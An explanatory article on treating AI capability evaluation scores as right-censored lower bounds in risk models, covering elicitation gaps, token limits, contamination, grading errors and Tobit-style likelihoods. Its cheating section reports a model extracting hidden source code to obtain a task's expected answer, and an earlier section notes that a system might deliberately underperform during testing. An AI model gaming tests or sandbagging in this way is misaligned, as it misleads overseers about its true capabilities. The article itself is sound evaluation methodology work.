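# Treating AI evaluation scores as censored lower bounds in statistical risk models

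## Why an evaluation score is usually a lower bound

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks, such as programming problems or simulated break-ins to computer networks, and measuring the share it solves. Developers and governments use the results to judge whether a model is safe to release, and risk analysts can use them in statistical models that estimate how much harm the system might cause. But a score also depends on how hard the evaluators worked to improve the model's performance. Better instructions, better tools, extra training or more computing time often raise the score later, so the first published score is usually a lower bound on what the model can do. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the analyst knows a bound on the value but not the value itself. Methods for censored data are well established, but to apply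 them to AI scores, an analyst has to decide what the score is a bound on and how far above it the true value might lie.

### What goes into a score

An evaluation score depends on more than the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of an evaluation, including the task, the metric, the prompting technique and the "operational context". That context includes how the evaluators access the model, its configuration settings, the tools it has, and its inference budget, meaning how many queries or how much text it may use. A headline result such as "the model solved 30% of the tasks" leaves out nearly all of this.

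Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning or more computation. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it act in steps. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and found that this omission was routine. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering), only 21.2% disclosed whether the evaluators had switched the reasoning on. Readers of the other articles cannot tell whether the test used one of the model's main abilities.

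### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe what they take to be most practitioners' view, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. These conditions cover everything outside the core network, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold. On this view, one set-up in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to prove ability, even if the model fails in every other set-up. To prove inability, an evaluator would have to try every set-up, including those that nobody has invented yet.

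Models also fail for many reasons that have little to do with ability. A model may refuse the request, or the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds unstable text generation, ambiguous wording and faults in the program that reads the answer, and recommends that evaluators diagnose a weakness only when a model fails consistently across similar items. This helps guard against random failures but is less useful against poor elicitation, because a scaffold that truncates long instructions will make the model fail every item that has them, and those failures will look consistent.

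Successes also need checking, because a model can answer correctly without having the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. Their real example is BERT, an older language model whose high scores on a test of logical inference came largely from three crude shortcuts about sentence structure. Its performance fell when researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. A model that has memorised the test from its training data can also score well without the ability. Harding and Sharadin therefore count a success only if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. Because scores can overstate ability in these ways, a score is usually, but not always, a lower bound.

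In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. They argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal, and that later fine-tuning, scaffolding or new ways of interacting with a model may let it succeed where it used to fail. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model first exploited 5% of one class of flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. They add that a model with some of the component skills might pick up the missing ones from material in its prompt, which makes it hard to treat a near-failure as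 evidence of safety.

The lower bound holds only for the kind of task in the test. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, Barnett and Thiergart accept the prediction that it will do about as well on further questions from the same set. Real attacks do not come from that set, so applying the bound to them needs a separate argument.

Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure to elicit a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the system lacks it. This is logically right, and the words "on its own" matter because a failure after three months of expert work should count for more than a failure after an afternoon. An analyst with records of how much past improvements in elicitation raised scores can quantify this difference and estimate the probability that the capability lies below some level. Such an estimate is weaker than the guarantee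 that Barnett and Thiergart rule out, and it can be no better than its assumptions about how much capability the evaluation missed.

### Every score presupposes a theory of capability

"Lower bound" makes sense only once somebody has said what the bound is on. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmark results are inferences which look like measurements, since treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what being capable means. Most evaluations silently adopt classical test theory, a model from the testing of people in which

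observed score = true score + random error,

with errors that average zero and do not depend on ability. Under that theory the average over all the questions is the natural estimate. Item response theory, which underlies many modern school tests, instead infers ability from which questions the test-taker got right, allowing for their difficulty. The two can disagree. When Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, one model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with the easier questions.

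A person's slips may be close to random, but a language model's performance varies systematically with the phrasing of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for each of these to the equation, alongside the random error. If every run uses the same poor prompt, averaging over more questions shrinks the random error but does not reduce the shift caused by the prompt.

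To estimate capability when phrasing matters, Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of phrasing average out to zero across the natural ways of asking a question. Capability is then a kind of average, so a score can fall above or below it and is not a lower bound. Treating a score as a lower bound requires a different theory, in which capability is what the model does when someone competent has tried to get the best from it. Which theory is right depends on the purpose. The average is the better measure of how well a model will serve ordinary users, and the high end is the better measure of what a determined attacker could get out of it.

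### Latent capability and the reference elicitation

Capability has no fixed meaning if it is defined as the best score under any possible elicitation, because a team with an unlimited budget for fine-tuning could train the model until it was in effect a different model. Harding and Sharadin run into the same problem with scaffolds, and suggest that a sufficiently complex scaffold is better seen as creating a new model.

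Researchers distinguish latent capabilities from absent ones in different ways. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the model can solve them within a computational budget. The budget is a useful idea, but treating capabilities that require training as absent is awkward for safety work, because an attacker who has stolen a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can fine-tune the model.

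Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that whether elicitation was adequate depends on the threat model. For misuse, evaluators have to find what malicious people could find. Access that outsiders lack, such as fine-tuning or versions without safety training, may give evaluators the advantage they need. They can feasibly match an amateur, but matching a hostile state is much harder, partly because what such a state can do is secret.

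The **reference elicitation** is the best elicitation that a specified kind of actor could achieve within a stated time and budget, for example a criminal group of five programmers with three months, $100,000 and ordinary customer access. The **latent capability**, written θ, is the performance the model would reach under the reference elicitation. It is latent only in the sense that nobody observes it directly, and it may include gains from fine-tuning. The same model has a higher θ for a state that has stolen its weights than for the criminal group, so a figure for θ is incomplete without the actor, time and budget.

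The definition fits misuse better than it fits harm from an AI system acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to assess autonomous harm, evaluators would need to get close to the model's true limit, because a system pursuing its own ends might use abilities that no human tester had found, or might deliberately underperform during the test. An analyst can still name a strong human team as the reference, but θ is then the capability that people could draw out, and the system might exceed it when acting on its own.

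### The scale, the gap and Bayes' rule

Percentages are an awkward scale for this work because they stop at 0 and 100. The log-odds scale removes these limits by replacing a success rate p with ln(p/(1−p)), so 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.85 and 70% becomes +0.85. An improvement of one unit on this scale takes a model from 30% to about 54%, but from 95% only to about 98%, and no finite improvement raises it above 100%. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite value on the scale and need separate treatment.

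The observed score, written s, is the test result under the elicitation actually used, put on the log-odds scale. The **elicitation gap**, written g, is the latent capability minus what the tested set-up would score without sampling noise. So, noise aside,

s = θ − g.

The gap is never negative, because the definition takes the reference elicitation to be the best within the actor's reach and the tested set-up to be within that reach too. If the evaluators had fine-tuning access and the actor would not, their score is not a lower bound for that actor. Sampling noise also makes the bound slightly inexact, since a set-up that would solve 30% of all such tasks might solve 34% of the ones in the test.

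One equation with two unknowns has no unique solution, so the analyst must bring in outside information about g. Bayesian statistics is a natural way to do this. A prior is a probability distribution over the unknowns before the new data arrive, and here it would describe how large elicitation gaps tend to be. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknowns. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, which is the analyst's updated distribution. The likelihood dominates when the data are informative, but a bare lower bound gives very little information about how far above it the true value lies, so the posterior for that distance depends mostly on the prior.

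### Which way the censoring runs

An evaluation score is right-censored when the latent capability may exceed it, though writers often get the direction of censoring wrong. Right-censored means that the analyst knows only that the value is at least some number. For example, a bicycle-hire firm that has lent out every bicycle knows only that demand was at least the size of its fleet.

An observation is left-censored when the analyst knows only that the value is at most some number. *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) gives two examples from economics: women's working hours, where 43.2% of the observations are zero, and counts of extramarital affairs, where 75.0% are. A continuous quantity, such as willingness to work, underlies the zeros and can be lower than the data can show. Similarly, if an AI model solves none of the tasks in a test, its performance in that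 set-up is somewhere below the lowest level the test can measure. This gives an upper bound for the tested set-up but not for θ, which may still be well above that level. An observation is interval-censored when the analyst knows only that the value lies between two numbers, as when a developer reports a success rate of "20 to 40%".

Some writers call a lower bound "left-censored", since the bound lies to the left of the true value on the number line. The standard terms name the side on which the hidden value lies, so a lower bound is "right-censored". The mistake matters because statistical software takes the type of censoring as an input. If an analyst enters "left" for a lower bound, the program treats the score as the *most* the model can do. A censored case stays in the data with its bound, unlike a truncated case, which never enters the data, such as a weak model left off a leaderboard.

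*Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) explains that when ordinary least-squares regression ignores censoring, the censored observations pull the estimates away from the true latent values. The economist James Tobin devised the censored regression now called the Tobit model to address this problem.

### What a risk model does with the score

A quantitative risk model turns measurements into a probability or an expected amount of harm. For example, it might start from an AI model's success rate on hacking tasks, derive the chance that an attacker using the AI model gets into a hospital's network, and end with an expected number of attacks a year. An analyst who enters the score as if it were the capability assumes that the gap between them is zero, the lowest value it can take. Because risk normally rises with capability, the risk estimate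 comes out too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risk model gives a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack if the success rate is 30%, and 4% if it is 50%. The test score is 30%, and better elicitation has an even chance of adding nothing or of raising the rate to 50%. The expected risk is 2.5%, but the analyst who used the raw score reports 1%. The error is more serious if a safety policy has a threshold c, the level of latent capability at which its conclusion changes. If c is 50%, the raw score puts the AI model well below the threshold, even though there is an even chance that it has already reached it.

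## Deciding which scores are lower bounds

Some evaluation scores fall far short of a model's latent capability, and some come close to it. Others exceed it because the model had a lucky run, had seen the answers in training, or cheated. An analyst should therefore code every score as right-censored, left-censored, interval-censored, near-exact, or unusable. This code later determines the form the score takes in the likelihood. A score is near-exact if the elicitation gap is probably small, and unusable if errors of unknown size could have pushed it in either direction.

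The analyst should record each score's code, and the reason for it, before fitting the model. The codes can change the final estimate considerably, and someone who has seen an unwelcome estimate may be tempted to recode a borderline score. Each code holds only for a stated reference elicitation, so the same score may need different codes for different actors.

### How much a token limit can hide

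Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a language model can use in each run, and a model that reaches the limit fails the task even if it was close to a solution. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

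In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, measured the effect of token limits across several fields. In their main experiment, they ran six models, released by OpenAI and Anthropic between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software engineering, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, HealthBench tests medical advice, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many disciplines. Every model used the same simple scaffold and attempted each task ten times.

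The researchers allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any was correct. In half of the runs the feedback showed only that the answer had been saved, and in the other half it showed whether the answer was right. If the model submitted nearly the same answer three times in a row, the scaffold ended the run.

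McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI had collected earlier on two hacking tests, bringing the totals to twelve models and seven benchmarks. On the first test, ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. In these tasks, the model must break into a system to find hidden text. On the second test, The Last Ones, five models had a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI and the security firm Irregular had already argued in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token limits to understand what recent models can do.

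The table gives the average gain on the five main benchmarks when the limit rises from its usual level to the one in the study. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two limits, which makes the benchmarks comparable.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
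| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues do not define the ± figures. Judging by their size, they are probably standard deviations across models. If so, the gains on FrontierMath varied between models by about as much as the average gain. The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 tasks.

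A small gain can be misleading if the token limit barely increased. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but the limit rose by little more than a third, so the score was still climbing steeply. The comparison also starts at the top of the usual range of limits, and some evaluators use less than a million tokens on TerminalBench. According to The Decoder, success rates on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between one and ten million tokens. An evaluation at the low end of the range would have missed most of that increase.

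Budget-limited scores are still common among newer models. *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, evaluated Claude Opus 5 at four settings with increasing amounts of reasoning. At the last setting, the model could not sit idle between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. *TasteVal* (2026) reports that the score rose across all four settings, so even the highest score may understate what the model could do with more reasoning.

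### The plateau rule

To judge whether a limit was still holding a model back, McFadyen and colleagues look at how fast its score was rising when the tokens ran out. If B is the limit and y(B) is the percentage score at that point, then

growth at the limit = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat growth below 1 as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a plateau means that the second half of the tokens added less than 0.3 points. A model that has solved 28% of the tasks by 5 million tokens and 30% by 10 million is gaining about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so an analyst should code its 30% as right-censored.

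By this rule, the scores of all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens, and those of all six on TerminalBench were still rising at 10 million. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had plateaued within 16,000 tokens. The other benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones generally kept improving, so a token limit that is high enough for one generation of models can be too low for the next.

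The rule is coarse when the test is small. The capture-the-flag set has 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs. One success in the second half of the tokens adds 0.28 points, just under the cut-off, and a second exceeds it. With five runs at each of the 12 FrontierMath tasks, a single late success would add 1.7 points and put the growth at 5.5. An analyst should therefore look at the number of late successes as well as the growth rate. In doubtful cases, it is safer to code the score as right-censored. This makes the estimate depend more on the gap prior, but coding an incomplete score as near-exact removes the gap from the model.

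### Why a plateau does not prove full elicitation

A plateau shows only that extra tokens had stopped helping in the evaluators' set-up. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before the 5-million-token limit when they had no feedback. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that splitting the same number of tokens across ten separate runs, instead of using them in one long run, would raise average success from 42% to 61% if a question counted as solved when any run solved it.

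The curve can also flatten because runs end before using all their tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and very few ran out of tokens. A run that has ended cannot succeed later, however many tokens remain. A better scaffold might have led the model to try something else. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one scaffold, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what simple methods can achieve.

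The near-exact code therefore requires both a plateau and an evaluation that matched the reference actor's scaffold, tools, number of attempts and any fine-tuning. Such a match is realistic mainly when the actor is an ordinary customer who uses the product much as the evaluators did.

### Feedback and luck

A score is not a lower bound if the evaluators gave the model help that the actor would not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Hackers often have this feedback because an attempted break-in either works or fails, and programmers can get it by running tests. But someone who asks an expert question because they do not know the answer cannot tell the model when it is wrong.

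Even the success rates from runs without feedback are higher than a real user might get, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and a user would have to pick out the right one. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or the last answer. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then moved away from it. The lower figure is the appropriate one to code for a user who cannot check the answers.

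Sampling noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but picking the best of several results biases the score upward. The same applies to grading errors. If a grader wrongly accepts an incorrect answer with probability p, the chance of at least one false success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the AISI study, the language model that graded Humanity's Last Exam wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers. McFadyen and colleagues take p as 0.05% and calculate an inflation of at most 0.5% for ten attempts and 4.9% for a hundred. With p at 0.26%, the top of their confidence interval, the same formula gives 2.6% and 23%. The true inflation is probably lower, since nearly all the disagreements between graders came from a few questions.

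HealthBench is harder to trust. A run's score there is the mark of its best answer, and the highest of several noisy marks tends to be one that the grader set too high. The grader's marks were unbiased on average, and McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise cancels out over many answers, but that applies to a plain average rather than a maximum. HealthBench scores therefore probably overstate the benefit of repeated answers somewhat.

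### Contamination and faulty tests

Contamination means the model's training data included the test tasks or their solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems from public software projects and finds errors that raise scores as well as errors that lower them.

To check for errors that raise scores, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized benchmark content. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from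 a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points out of 100, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

The downward errors came from the tests that decide whether a solution is correct. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests accepted only solutions with specific details, such as a function name that the problem statement never mentioned. Others checked for features that the statement had left out.

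A score on this benchmark may therefore be too high or too low by an unknown amount, and an analyst should code it as unusable. Rescoring without the flawed and contaminated problems would help only partly, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 usually solved. OpenAI has stopped reporting the scores and recommends SWE-Bench Pro, where it found contamination rarer and less severe.

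Automatic tests can also be too lenient. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A score from automatic checks is a lower bound on the ability to pass them, but it may overstate the ability to produce usable work.

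### Cheating

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

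The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it is not a neutral compromise.

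A run with cheating does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting all such runs as failures gives the lowest estimate the data allow, 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives the highest, 270 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, so the upper figure is of little use, and the result is better coded as right-censored at 11.3 hours than as interval-censored between the two. Sampling error extends the lower bound down to 5 hours. Even this coding assumes that METR caught nearly all of the cheating, because any it missed would have counted as success.

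The right treatment also depends on the risk being modeled. Harding and Sharadin's argument implies that a stolen answer is not evidence that a model can write software. But when the risk is that AI systems break into computers, the ability to find and exploit a flaw in the test environment is part of what the analyst wants to measure.

### Limits set by the test

A test can also be too easy for the model. If the model solves nearly every task, its score gives little information about how it would do on harder ones. In the equation s = θ − g, poor elicitation leaves the analyst with a known s and an unknown gap g. When the test is too easy, s is itself only a lower bound, and there is still an unknown elicitation gap. More tokens would fix only the elicitation problem, so the analyst would also need harder tasks.

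METR's published result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is a lower bound, a horizon of at least 16 hours. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder reports that the model was the first to reach that range and that METR gives no precise estimates there. When METR (2026) expanded the test in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer.

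Even "at least 16 hours" may be slightly too high. Noise in the estimated human times flattens the fitted curve of success against task length. If a model succeeds on most of the tasks, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which inflates the estimated horizon. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might cut the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut would reduce 16 hours to about 11. An analyst could still code the score as right-censored and allow for some error in the bound.

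Both limits can affect the same test. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks take a human expert 12 hours at most, and AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per run for its time-horizon estimates. It found that even with this limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's explanation that without the limit, success rates would be so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate". The low token limit keeps some scores within the range of the test, but they understate what the models can do.

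Which limit applies may also depend on the scaffold. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in a specialised one. Only the second score is close to the test's maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which can only be a lower bound.

The highest achievable score may be well below 100%. The audit of SWE-bench Verified implies that about 82 of its 500 problems are flawed. If nobody could solve those honestly, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would be close to it despite appearing to have room for improvement.

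Test developers can raise the ceiling. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. A score that was right-censored on the old tasks may not be censored on the new ones, so the analyst should record the test version with every score.

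### Assigning the code

An analyst can assign the codes by making the following checks in order:

1. Write down the reference elicitation and the details of the test, including the versions of the model and the tasks, the token limit, the scaffold, the number of attempts, any feedback and the scoring rule.
2. Look for contamination, cheating, grading errors and selective reporting. Rescore the results where possible, for example by counting cheated runs as failures. If serious errors remain and their size is unknown, code the score as unusable.
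3. Compare the set-up with what the actor could achieve. If the model had help that the actor would lack, look for a result without it. If there is none, the score is left-censored when the set-up was at least as good as the actor's in every other respect, and unusable otherwise.
4. Check whether the score is near the top or bottom of what the test can measure.
5. Apply the plateau rule, and ask whether the rest of the elicitation matched the reference.

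Missing information will often determine how a score is classified. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks, 69% did not state a token limit and 46% did not state how many answers the model could submit. The plateau rule requires the score at two or more token limits, so a score reported without them cannot be classified as near-exact. It can still be classified as right-censored if there is good reason to think that nothing has pushed it up.

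| Code | What the analyst knows | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact | θ is close to the score | A plateau in tokens; elicitation that matches the reference in every other respect; no serious upward errors; a score well inside the test's range | A single-answer HealthBench score on a plateau, for an ordinary user with a similar set-up |
| Right-censored | θ is at least the score | Elicitation within the actor's reach; checks for contamination, cheating and lenient grading; growth at the token limit, a known shortfall in elicitation, or a score near the test's ceiling | Capture-the-flag scores at 50 million tokens; Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more |
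| Left-censored | θ is at most the score; after a score of zero, only the tested set-up has an upper bound | Elicitation at least as good as the actor's in every respect and better in some, with no errors that lower the score; or no tasks solved | A score with fine-tuning and correctness feedback, for an actor who has neither |
| Interval-censored | θ lies between two values | A valid lower bound and a valid upper bound, both within the test's reliable range | A reported range of 20 to 40%, if the elicitation matched the reference |
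| Unusable | No reliable bound in either direction | Signs of upward errors that the analyst can neither remove nor measure, or too little documentation to rule them out | SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI's audit |

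## Writing the likelihood for censored scores

Each code corresponds to a different term in the likelihood. The terms come from the Tobit model, which Tobin published in "Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables" (*Econometrica* 26(1), 1958). His data on household spending on durable goods contained many zeros because some households had bought none. Amemiya (1982) explains in *Tobit Models* that the zeros rule out an ordinary regression, since a smooth distribution around a straight line would almost never produce several observations at exactly the same value.

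### From household spending to test scores

In Amemiya's version of the derivation, each household has a desired level of spending, y*, which depends on its income x and on a random error u:

y* = β₁ + β₂x + u.

If y* is no higher than the price of the cheapest item, y₀, the household buys nothing, and the researcher learns only that y* is at most y₀. A household that did buy something contributes the probability density of y* at the amount it spent, written f(y). For a household that bought nothing, every value of y* up to y₀ fits the data, so its contribution is the total probability of all those values, written F(y₀). If the households are independent, the likelihood is the product of their contributions:

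L = ∏ F(y₀) × ∏ f(y),

where the first product runs over the households that bought nothing and the second over the rest. Tobin fitted such a model to 735 households, using the age of the head of the household and the ratio of liquid assets to income to predict the share of income spent on durables.

Amemiya shows that dropping the zeros and running a least-squares regression on the positive amounts also gives biased estimates, because a household with low predicted spending enters the data only if its random error is high. An analyst who keeps only near-exact AI scores makes the same mistake in the other direction. A model is more likely to reach a plateau within the evaluators' budget if its capability is low, so the remaining sample contains too many weak models.

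Tobin's zeros were left-censored and most capability scores are right-censored, so the analyst needs the other tail of the distribution. Let the latent capability of model i be

θᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ,

where μᵢ is a prediction from known facts about the model, such as its release date or training computation, and eᵢ is a normal error with standard deviation σ. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the standard normal cumulative probability, the area under the bell curve to the left of a point.

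As a running example, suppose an AI model solves 60 of 200 tasks. Its success rate is 30%, so s = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. Suppose also that μ = −0.5 and σ = 1. The table gives this score's contribution under each code.

| Code | Contribution to the likelihood | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact | (1/σ) φ((s − μ)/σ) | 0.376 (a density) |
| Right-censored | 1 − Φ((s − μ)/σ) | 0.636 |
| Left-censored | Φ((s − μ)/σ) | 0.364 |
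| Interval-censored between l and u | Φ((u − μ)/σ) − Φ((l − μ)/σ) | 0.569 if l = −0.847 and u = 1 |

*Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression Under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) gives the first three terms for laboratory measurements with a lower and an upper detection limit. The same reasoning gives the interval term, which is the probability below u minus the probability below l. An unusable score contributes no term to the likelihood.

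In Tobin's model every household has the same limit, but AI scores come from different tests with different budgets, so each right-censored score needs its own limit. This is not a problem if the limits are known. Amemiya warns that a model whose limits vary and are unknown is "not generally estimable", so a developer's statement that its score "understates the model's ability" is of no use without the score itself. Standard statistics software can handle individual limits. Stata, for example, accepts either a single number or a column of limits.

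### Adding sampling error

The formulas so far treat the measured score as the exact success rate of the tested set-up. With n independent tasks and a measured success rate p, the standard error on the log-odds scale is approximately

SE = 1/√(np(1 − p)).

For 60 successes in 200 tasks this is 1/√42, or 0.154. With the same success rate on only 20 tasks it would be 0.49.

With this error included, the measured score is s = θ − g + ε, where g is the elicitation gap and ε is the sampling error. If the score is near-exact, g is about zero and s has variance σ² + SE². If it is right-censored, the analyst knows only that g is at least zero, so θ + ε is at least s. Since θ + ε also has variance σ² + SE², both cases use √(σ² + SE²) in place of σ. The same replacement works for left-censored scores. In the running example, it lowers the right-censored term only from 0.636 to 0.634.

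The formula for SE assumes independent trials, but repeated runs at the same task are not independent. With AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five runs at each, the log-odds of a 30% success rate have a standard error of 0.12 if the analyst counts 355 independent trials, and 0.26 if the analyst counts 71. The larger figure is close to the truth if the analyst wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind and the model tends to solve a task either every time or never.

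### Scores of zero and 100%

Scores of 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so researchers often move them inward by a small constant. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI services has fallen, using a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu moved the 89 scores of exactly 0 or 1 inward by 0.001 before taking log-odds. Halving this constant changed the estimated annual fall in the log price only from 0.50 to 0.49.

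The choice of constant can matter a great deal in a smaller data set. Kosmidis and Zeileis (2025), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses*, reanalysed the reading scores of 44 children, 13 of whom had perfect marks, to test whether the relation between IQ and reading accuracy differed between dyslexic children and the others. As they varied the constant from a millionth to a tenth, the evidence for a difference went from weak to strong. They call the constant ad hoc and describe two-sided censoring as a well-known alternative. Under censoring, a perfect mark means that the child's ability was at least high enough to complete every item.

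For a risk model, the constant is worst when the test is short. Suppose a model solves none of 20 tasks. Moving the score to 0.001 turns it into a measurement of −6.9 on the log-odds scale, yet a model with a true success rate of 10% would also score zero about one time in eight. Halving the constant would move the "measurement" by another 0.7. The binomial distribution avoids the problem. If the tested set-up has success rate p, the probability of no successes in n independent tasks is

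(1 − p)ⁿ,

and the analyst can use this directly as the likelihood term for the tested set-up. It is close to 1 when p is tiny and falls smoothly as p rises, much like a left-censored term without a sharp limit. For a perfect score the term is pⁿ.

The same expression gives a test of whether a capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treat the claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀, runs n independent trials and asks whether the number of successes is low enough to reject the hypothesis that the true rate is p₀ or higher. With no successes, the evaluator can reject it at the 5% level if

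(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

This takes 299 trials for a threshold of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A clean result on 20 tasks rules out only rates above about 14%.

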